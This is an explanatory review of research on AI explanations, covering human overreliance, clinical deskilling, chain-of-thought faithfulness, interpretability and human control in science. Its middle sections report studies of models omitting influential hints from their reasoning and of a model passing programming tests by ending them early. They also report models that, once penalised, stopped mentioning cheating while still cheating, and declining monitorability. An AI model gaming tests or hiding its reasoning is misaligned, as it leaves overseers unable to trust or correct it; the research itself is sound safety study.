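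Experiments on individual language models suggest that explanations increase people's reliance on answers at least partly through persuasion. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in the same year that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

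Peer review takes time, so even these results concern models well behind the best of late 2026. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for people to spot, so better models may not have solved the problem.

### Feeling that one understands

People overestimate their understanding of many things besides computers. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how each device worked, people rated their understanding lower. The psychologists called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it weaker for facts and for procedures such as cooking a dish. People may mistake being able to see or use a device's parts for knowing how they work together.

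Explanations of learned models can create the same illusion of understanding. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues showed non-technical users SHAP scores for individual predictions. After the researchers tested them on the model, the users rated their own understanding of it lower than before.

People's stated confidence in a model can also differ from how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-input model's weights reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the eight-input black box reported in theirs, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The small difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment. Surveys of doctors are therefore weak evidence that explanations help. The 2026 review of medical imaging describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trustworthiness,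 but such a survey cannot show whether the maps improved diagnoses. The review judged only eight of its studies, about one in six, to have a low risk of bias.

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued that AI tools could produce such illusions across whole sciences. They feared that scientists would produce more research while understanding less. Scientists who get accurate predictions from a model may believe that they understand a phenomenon better than they do. They may also favour questions that AI tools can answer and mistake these for all the questions worth asking. And they may treat the tools as objective, although the tools reflect the data and choices of the people who built them.

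Their argument extends findings about individuals to whole communities, and nobody has measured the effect in a scientific field. Scientists are also better protected than crowd workers, because rivals check their work. The mathematicians who used a network to study knots could not have fooled themselves for long, because they had to prove their result. But rivals who use the same tools may have the same blind spots, and in many fields a successful prediction is easier to publish than an admission that nobody knows why it succeeded.

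### Asking for a judgement first, and showing uncertainty

An alternative to explanation is to have people make their own prediction before they see the model's. In the remaining apartment experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before learning that a model would help them. Seeing the model's weights then did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think pricing an apartment unaided may have made people notice its odd layout. However, they were comparing separate experiments, and in this one the screen showed people their own earlier price instead of their guess at the model's, which could also have kept their final estimates down.

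Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2021, with 199 people. They made some participants decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received advice with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. A company that chooses its software by customer satisfaction may therefore choose the design that does least to prevent people from accepting wrong suggestions.

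Another approach is to show how uncertain a prediction is. Participants in Bansal's experiment who saw the model's confidence did as well without an explanation as with one. But every group that had a model's help saw its confidence, so the experiment cannot show that this information helped. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) studied predictions based on unreliable measurements. Showing people how the unreliability affected each input's score improved their understanding and trust but not their decisions, and it slowed them down. They made better decisions when the researchers reduced the scores of the unreliable inputs and gave more weight to the others.

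Uncertainty estimates can also mislead people if developers present them badly. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a program that gives a range for the stage of a patient's breast cancer. If the ranges are so wide that many healthy patients might seem to have early cancer, doctors may start to overrule the program every time, even when it is right.

Hospitals can also use uncertainty to divide work between doctors and a model. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) examined chest X-rays for a severe form of lung failure. The model was often more accurate than doctors on X-rays they were unsure about, and doctors were more accurate than the model when it was unsure. Having the model read every X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to doctors was more accurate than using either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results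 when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this comparison was exploratory too.

This arrangement improves accuracy by removing human judgement from the cases where the model is confident. If the model is confident but wrong, as the biased pneumonia model might be about an 85-year-old, no doctor will review the prediction. Doctors would also get less practice with routine X-rays.

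### Doctors who got used to help

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use software that marks possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without the software once they had got used to it. After the software was introduced at four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

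A fall of six percentage points is large, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because that time can strongly affect how many growths doctors find. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind of growth, did not fall.

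The detection rate with the software was 25.3%, also below the earlier unaided rate, although that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skills had already declined. Two simpler possibilities are that the later patients had fewer adenomas and that busier doctors examined everyone less thoroughly.

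A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they had similar software (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
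|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the software. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, these doctors were no better or worse afterwards than before. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result for the experienced doctors is more reliable. The data for the experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the Polish one, but do not rule out a smaller one.

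The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors for longer, but it also lacked a comparison group that never used the software. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets another colonoscopy study as reassuring. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence about clinicians' skills after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. For now, loss of skill is a plausible risk that doctors should monitor, but the best-known evidence for it is weak.

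### Explanation as a safeguard

In experiments, users who received explanations often accepted wrong advice as readily as users who did not, and sometimes more readily. These results give little support to regulators' hope that people who can see a model's reasons will catch its mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. But a hospital does not make a biased model safe by adding heat maps and counting on its doctors to notice the bias.

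People did better when something directed them to a fact they could check, such as an apartment's odd layout or the source of a claim. An institution can test whether its own explanations help in this way by mixing old cases that the model got wrong into its employees' ordinary work, showing the explanations to half of the employees, and comparing how many errors each group catches.

These experiments test people who use a model to judge someone else's case, so they provide little evidence about Vredenburgh's argument that people need explanations to contest decisions about themselves. A crowd worker has no particular reason to doubt a model's output about a stranger's beer review, whereas an applicant who hears that she was refused a loan for paying late eight times has a strong reason to check, and may know at once that the stated reason is false.

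## Written reasoning and the study of a model's internals, 2023 to 2026

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, so anyone can ask it for an explanation and get one in ordinary sentences. LIME and Shapley values need a separate program to explain a network's prediction, whereas a language model produces both the prediction and the explanation. An applicant refused by a bank can reject a reason she knows to be false, but if the bank uses a language model, she may receive a fluent paragraph that is much harder to fault.

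The explanation may still be unfaithful to how the network reached its answer, because the network learned to write explanations by predicting text that people wrote, and people's explanations describe how people reason.

### Working that becomes part of the input

A language model produces one word, or piece of a word, at a time. For each one, the network takes in all the text so far, passes it through its layers and gives a probability to every possible next word. If the model writes out steps before the answer, those steps become part of the input for everything that follows. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, it can write 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, and then it only has to add the results. Since late 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models* to write a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

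Written reasoning differs from post-hoc explanations because steps written before the answer can help produce it. A person who reads those steps may therefore be reading part of the computation. But a model that could have answered without the steps may have reached its answer some other way.

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning. They found that models depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and very little in others.

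### Planting a hint

Researchers can also test faithfulness by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint on 50 of them, or 25%. Models also change some answers at random. If 20 of the 200 switches would have happened without the hint, the hint caused only 180, and the rate is 50 out of 180, or about 28%.

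In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues did the best-known early study of whether language models' written explanations reveal what influenced their answers, using GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. In one experiment, after seeing example questions whose correct answer was always (A), the models chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Biases like this lowered accuracy on a set of 13 tasks by as much as 36 percentage points. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) treats the study as the founding demonstration that features of a question can influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

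Reasoning models write much more, but they still often leave out what changed their answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two of them with several kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. One hint was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answer, which a supervisor would particularly want to know. Claude's reasoning mentioned that hint 41% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 19%.

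Anthropic then trained a model on difficult problems where written reasoning should be useful. The model mentioned hints in its reasoning more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

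Other results are more encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the cues that had influenced them significantly more often than ordinary language models did. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate Anthropic reported. The paper suggests that the difference may be due to its more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and its broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general. Even at the higher rate, the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in a quarter of the answers that the hint had changed.

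*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A student who overhears that the answer is C might check C first, find a sound argument for it and write it down. The argument is genuine and a teacher can mark it, though she leaves out why she started with C.

This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a fabrication. But someone who wants to know what would have changed the answer needs to know about the hint, because the model would have chosen a different answer without it. If an applicant's name had influenced a loan decision in the same way, a sound paragraph about her income would not make up for omitting the name's influence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes worse cases, in which models wrote in their reasoning that the question contained no hint, although the hint had affected the answer.

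### Penalising what the model writes

Written reasoning can be useful to a supervisor even if it is often incomplete. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks by ending the tests early so that it seemed to have passed. A second model monitoring it caught 60% of these cases from its actions alone, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

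OpenAI's researchers penalised a model during training when its written reasoning showed cheating. The model cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating.

Google found a similar effect by accident. A small training run penalized shortcuts in the written reasoning as well as in the solutions. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report, gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

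Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and its reasoning left 11 unmentioned. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, it would take 126 at the end and leave about 46 unmentioned. The number mentioned would fall from 89 to about 80, so someone who judged the model by how often its reasoning mentioned cheating would have thought it was improving.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward process, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. However, OpenAI had seen the same pattern a year earlier.

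The same thing could happen with explanations meant for the public. If a bank trained its model to write explanations that customers did not complain about, the model might state objectionable reasons less often but still base its decisions on them just as often.

### Solving problems without written steps

People can expect to find the important steps in a model's reasoning only if the model needs to write them down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how difficult a maths problem a model can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was an estimated six minutes.

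This result shows that many problems no longer require GPT-6 Astra to write out its reasoning, not that the reasoning it does write is unfaithful. A person would probably need less than 40 minutes to decide on an ordinary loan application.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, investigated where this ability comes from, using models at OpenAI. They found that it improves as a model gets better at predicting text in the first stage of training. Developers measure that skill by *perplexity*:

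perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*wᵢ*) ]

Here *N* is the number of words in a text, and *p*(*wᵢ*) is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the next two words, its perplexity over them would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Developers try hard to lower perplexity because doing so usually makes a model more generally capable, so they cannot easily avoid the side effect without giving up some of that improvement.

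Some changes to a network's design have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes its data through the same layers several times. Such a network can carry out more steps before producing each word, so it has less need to write down intermediate results.

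Wang, Low and colleagues also studied how well models can control the content of their reasoning. Later training, in which a model is rewarded for good results or learns from text written by other models, can increase this control. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

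Developers may be able to counteract some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information:

*I*(*R*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y* before anyone reads the reasoning *R*, and *H*(*Y* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model answers yes and no equally often, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If a reader can then predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so reading the reasoning removed about 0.53 bits.

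Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors because of earlier training, and monitoring improved for all three. The reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict, so it gives the model no direct incentive to hide things from the monitor. But reasoning can be informative about an answer without being faithful. For example, a passage that only stated the answer in advance would predict it perfectly without showing how the model reached it.

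### Finding directions inside a network

Researchers can study a model's internal parts instead of relying on what it writes. For each input, every neuron in a layer outputs a number, and these numbers form a list, *z*. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons. They represent a concept by another list of numbers, *v*, called a direction. To measure how strongly the concept is present, they multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add the products, written *v* · *z*.

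Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used this approach on AlphaZero, a program made by Google DeepMind that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. To find the direction for a known concept, they collected positions with and without it and searched for a *v* with few non-zero entries such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

for every pair of positions, where *z*⁺ comes from a position with the concept and *z*⁻ from one without it. As a toy example with three neurons, suppose that two positions with the concept give (5, 4, 1) and (2, 3, 0), and two without it give (5, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 4). The direction (0, 1, 0) works, because it scores the first two positions 4 and 3 and the others 1 and 2. One of the AlphaZero layers they studied has 16,384 neurons.

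They then checked each direction on new positions. In that layer, the inequality held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for a set of concepts from Stockfish, another chess program. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had also found many human concepts in the network, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games.

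A network may contain information that it does not use, so finding a direction is not enough. Schut and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity and watched what happened to its moves. They replaced *z* with

*z̃* = (1 − α)*z* + αβ(‖*z*‖ / ‖*v*‖)*v*

where ‖*z*‖ and ‖*v*‖ are the lengths of the two lists, and α and β control how far the activity moves towards the concept. On puzzles about a given strategic theme, strengthening that theme's direction could help AlphaZero find the right move. The directions that had done best on new positions helped most. This is better evidence than a saliency map usually provides, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

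### How Claude adds two numbers

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used related methods to study how a small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They approximated the network with a more readable one built from *features*, patterns of activity that tend to have a recognisable meaning, and traced which features influenced which others. They tested their findings by suppressing or strengthening features in the original network.

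One group of features in the model estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. Another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, whose sum ends in 5. Together these led to 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the method that children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The model described a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it did not use that way itself. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own method for doing arithmetic.

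The difference would matter to someone predicting the model's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model that doesn't carry, and instead combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, could get 85 or 105 if its estimate were too far off. Practising carrying would help the pupil, but there is no reason to think it would fix the model.

The case is unusually clear because there are only a few ways to add two numbers and people know them all. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short prompts it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse. Those figures are for a small model from 2025, and there is much more to explain in larger models. In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had so far relied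 on models' written reasoning as well, even though developers can also monitor models' actions and internal activity.

For now, studying a network's internals can show that a particular explanation is wrong or that a particular concept affects an answer, but it cannot fully explain an ordinary answer from a large model. Researchers have explained only some of the mechanisms in these models, and nobody can assume that the rest work the same way.

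### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues mainly wanted to find chess concepts that people did not already have, and to teach people those concepts. They used the known concepts only to test the method.

The researchers started with positions where a late version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker one chose different moves. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many continuations and chooses the most promising. The researchers looked for directions that scored higher all along the chosen continuation than along the rejected ones, because such a direction might represent the idea behind the plan.

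Most of the directions they found were no use for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. It improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions. The researchers then compared how well each remaining direction could be reconstructed from AlphaZero's games and from human games. They discarded 27.1% of them as not distinctive enough of AlphaZero, which left about 17 of every 1,000 original directions.

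The pupils were four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, report these scores without identifying the players:

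| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the players' notes show that they sometimes considered that move but chose another.

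In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to threaten an enemy knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The extra move has a subtle benefit because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king more exposed. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. If the pawn has not moved, the same sacrifice loses. After studying the continuation, the grandmaster called the move "clever". On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four.

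Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed an important part of the plan behind it. In a later puzzle, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because of a reply that AlphaZero could answer. So finding the correct move did not always show that the player had grasped the idea, and studying the examples did not always help.

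Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Only four players took part, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some of them. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with people who search for unusual ideas professionally. They could have tested it by having some grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games instead of concept examples, a comparison they made only with the network. The scores are therefore reasonable evidence that the players learned something from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learned these 13 concepts.

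The concepts are also hard to put into words. The researchers describe the one in the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats to exploit an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but warn that this description may be incomplete. They acknowledge that what the puzzles have in common may not be obvious to a person. Weinberger had said that people could not get practical maxims from AlphaGo, and the grandmasters did not get any from AlphaZero either, but learned from examples, as chess students often do.

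The experiment still weakens the idea that people cannot learn the knowledge in a network because no one can take in its weights. The grandmasters did not need to know about the weights, although the researchers had to study the network's activity to choose the examples. It is unknown how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn this way, because the researchers looked only for concepts that a single direction in the network's activity can represent, and kept only those that another network could learn quickly.

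Chess is also a favourable case, because the players already knew nearly everything people know about the game and a computer can show them what happens after any move. A grandmaster can play out the queen sacrifice with and without the pawn move, see why it works in one case and fails in the other, and so have a reason for the bishop move that does not depend on AlphaZero's record. A doctor who learned a new pattern from a diagnostic model would have to wait for evidence from patients.

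## Whether people still decide what machine results mean

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned ideas they could use without the program. Paul Humphreys doubted that scientists would always manage this. He argued in 2009 that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". If he was right, people may keep running the models and publishing the results but lose their say over what the results mean.

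### Humphreys's argument

Scientists have long used instruments that outdo their senses, but they described their findings using theories made for human minds. Humphreys thought computers were different because they had become better authorities than people in some fields. He distinguished a *hybrid* scenario, in which people and machines share the work, from an *automated* one, in which machines do all of it. Science was still hybrid, so equations and displays had to suit both the computer and its users. Those users faced what he called the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

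He quoted an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data, and nobody could find turbulence or temperature in it without already having those concepts. Physicists have those concepts, but some simulations produce large-scale patterns that people have to invent new descriptions for afterwards. In *Conceptual Sea Changes*, Humphreys (2010) added that computation was reshaping the concepts science uses.

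In later work he applied the argument to neural networks, as Emanuele Ratti explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. People choose a network's architecture, but training produces its internal representations. A psychiatrist might measure the thickness of the cortex in a brain scan and give that number to a model. A network that learns its own features from the pixels produces numbers that may not correspond to anything psychiatrists have a word for. If nobody can translate those numbers into psychiatric terms, scientists cannot say what the network's results imply about the brain, or whether those results meet psychiatry's standards.

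One can dispute that a network has representations of its own. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes views on which a scientific representation must meet the needs of limited human users. On such a view, patterns that nobody can use to reason about the brain do not yet represent it. Accepting this would mostly change how the problem is described, since psychiatrists would still be relying on outputs they could not put into their own terms.

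### Ratti's two conditions for control

Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic. To say what scientists stand to lose, he borrows from the debate about autonomous weapons. An officer who approves every target on a screen is "in the loop", but has no real control if she cannot influence the system or understand it. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control of such systems, and Ratti adapts them to science:

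- **Tracking:** what a method does answers to the standards of the field, and scientists can establish that it does.
- **Tracing:** at least one scientist can follow how a result came about, in terms the field accepts.

Biologists have both kinds of control over the polymerase chain reaction, the usual way of copying DNA. They can check each step against accepted benchmarks (tracking) and explain how the steps led to the outcome (tracing). Control comes in degrees and does not guarantee a correct result, but it makes mistakes easier to find. Tracking fails when a network sorts scans into cancer and non-cancer by stray marks in the images. Tracing is difficult when imperceptible changes to a few pixels make a network's performance collapse.

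Ratti's main example comes from cancer genomics, the study of the genetic changes in tumours. Molecular biologists traditionally want a mechanism, an account of which genes and proteins take part, what each one does and how they are organised. To get one from a learned model, they would have to match the model's components, and then the relations between those components, with biological ones. Ratti and López-Rubio argued in 2021 that this is impossible. The models predict better with more features, but the more parts a mechanism has, the harder it is to grasp how they fit together.

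Biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types, which does not require knowing the mechanism. They can check whether the model's classes are coherent and identify stable conditions by comparing them with clinical and laboratory measures. The same model can therefore fail the tracking condition when used to explain cancer but meet it when used to classify tumours. Ratti concludes that opacity removes control only for some scientific goals.

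This is a good answer to the claim that opacity excludes people altogether, but it works best when the model's classes roughly agree with what doctors can already measure. A class that agrees with every existing measure adds little, while if a class agrees with none, biologists have to decide whether they have found a new kind of tumour or an accident of the data. The existing measures may not settle that question.

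### Choosing which errors matter

Ratti's second reply is that a learned model includes much more than its internal representations. People define the problem, collect the data and decide what counts as good performance. For example, researchers may want medical data that are both complete and representative of the population. Adding records from a poorly served district might make the data more representative but less complete, so somebody has to decide which matters more.

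The same is true of error measures. *Precision* is another name for positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, and *recall* is another name for sensitivity, the share of real cases found. Researchers often combine them in a single score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

They choose β themselves, and a value above 1 gives more weight to recall. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tissue samples contain a tumour. With a strict threshold, a network flags 60 samples, 54 of them correctly. With a lenient threshold, it flags 180, 90 of them correctly.

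| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours missed | 46 | 10 |
| False alarms | 6 | 90 |
| Precision | 90% | 50% |
| Recall | 54% | 90% |
| F with β = 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| F with β = 2 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The strict threshold scores higher if β is 1, and the lenient one scores higher if β is 2. No calculation can determine which β is right, because that depends on how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to alarm a healthy person. Ratti takes such judgements as evidence that people remain central to the work, however opaque the network is.

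These choices let people decide what the network is for. But Humphreys was worried about what its results mean, and a researcher can choose β carefully without knowing what the network responds to in a tissue sample. Ratti claims only that people keep partial control, which seems right.

In *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from neuroscience. To predict the brain activity of someone reading a story, researchers used to describe the text by features they had chosen, such as the length of each word or its grammatical category. They now get better predictions from the internal activity of a language model processing the same text. Critics object that someone could predict the hands of an analogue clock perfectly from a digital one and learn nothing about how either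 works. Styger and colleagues accept that researchers have given up some control for accuracy, but argue that people still choose the texts, the recordings and the network, and can investigate why some choices give better predictions than others. They conclude that machines displace people only to a degree, and that people cannot hand over the interpretation of results to machines.

Krenn and Champion (2026) propose a research programme for building autonomous machine scientists, and want to describe the traits of a good researcher in terms that apply equally to people and machines. Humphreys left this automated scenario for later. A language model can already write interpretations of results, and some will be good. So if people cannot hand over the task of interpreting results, it must be because someone has to answer for the interpretation, even if a machine writes it.

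### Tools that favour some goals

Ratti concedes to Humphreys that a technology, including a learned model in science, works only if the people around it behave in ways that let it work. Even if molecular biologists regard mechanisms as the aim of their field, a laboratory that relies on learned models will tend to take up questions of prediction and classification, because the models are good at those. The laboratory can then check its results against high standards, but the models have helped determine those standards. Ratti adds that all scientific methods probably have some influence of this kind.

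Publication records fit his account. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of scientific publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning terms and found 4.9 million that used at least one. They classed techniques such as linear and logistic regression as tools for inference, which researchers use to learn how variables are related, and deep networks as tools for prediction. Since about 2015, work with deep networks has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in every domain. Work with linear and logistic regression has grown more slowly than the literature in the health and social sciences.

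These counts are only a rough guide to what scientists want to know. Researchers also use logistic regression for prediction, as Epic did in its sepsis model, and some may no longer bother to mention such an ordinary method in an abstract. In the social sciences, regression's share of the machine-learning papers was steady or slightly higher after 2015 than before. The counts also cannot show that the tools changed anyone's aims, since some scientists may have wanted predictions all along but lacked the means to make them. Méndez Isla and her co-authors also cite a finding closer to the effect Ratti describes, from a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues, that AI narrows research in the natural sciences towards topics that already have plenty of data.

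Until about 2021, most researchers who used deep networks trained them on their own data and could report how they did it. Researchers who use a commercial language model control only the prompt. The company chooses the training data and can update the model, so another laboratory may be unable to repeat the work. People outside the field then have much of what Ratti counts as human control over a model.

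### Readings, skills and correction

In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Razeghi (2026) starts from hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. He proposes that people treat a language model's output as a candidate reading, with no authority until a person has placed it, checked it and taken responsibility for it. The person places a reading by stating its sources, its scope and the values it assumes, and checks it by finding the supporting passages and considering other defensible readings.

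Suppose a lawyer asks a language model what a court decided, and the answer accurately summarises the majority's opinion but omits a dissent. The lawyer may then take a contested question for a settled one. Razeghi calls this *interpretive misplacement*, and fact-checking each sentence would not reveal it. He proposes a recorded procedure in which people collect several interpretations, write down the assumptions behind each, revise them when someone objects, and name the person who authorises the final one. He has not tested whether this improves anyone's judgement. The experiments on overreliance give some reason to doubt that it would, because many people accepted wrong advice even when they had the means to question it.

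Michael Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, holds that someone has practical understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it successfully for their purposes in varied conditions and are responsible for having gained those skills. People with sharper eyesight do not understand more, because good eyesight is an ability but not an achievement. A radiologist who has learned to find tumours in X-rays does understand something, even if she cannot state her method.

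On this account AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not understand proteins, because it is not responsible for anything it does. Stuart does not argue for that premise at length and says he is following most philosophers. But a laboratory that uses AlphaFold can have practical understanding if its members have developed the relevant skills. He says that any laboratory using the program has some practical understanding of protein folding. That seems too broad, because a technician who can only enter a sequence and save the result lacks a biologist's ability to tell when a predicted shape is implausible and what to try next.

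This account helps with Humphreys's predicament because people can have the skill without translating the network's representations. It also sets a higher standard than a signature. Razeghi's procedure identifies who is responsible for a reading, and Stuart's definition gives a way to ask whether that person was competent to judge it.

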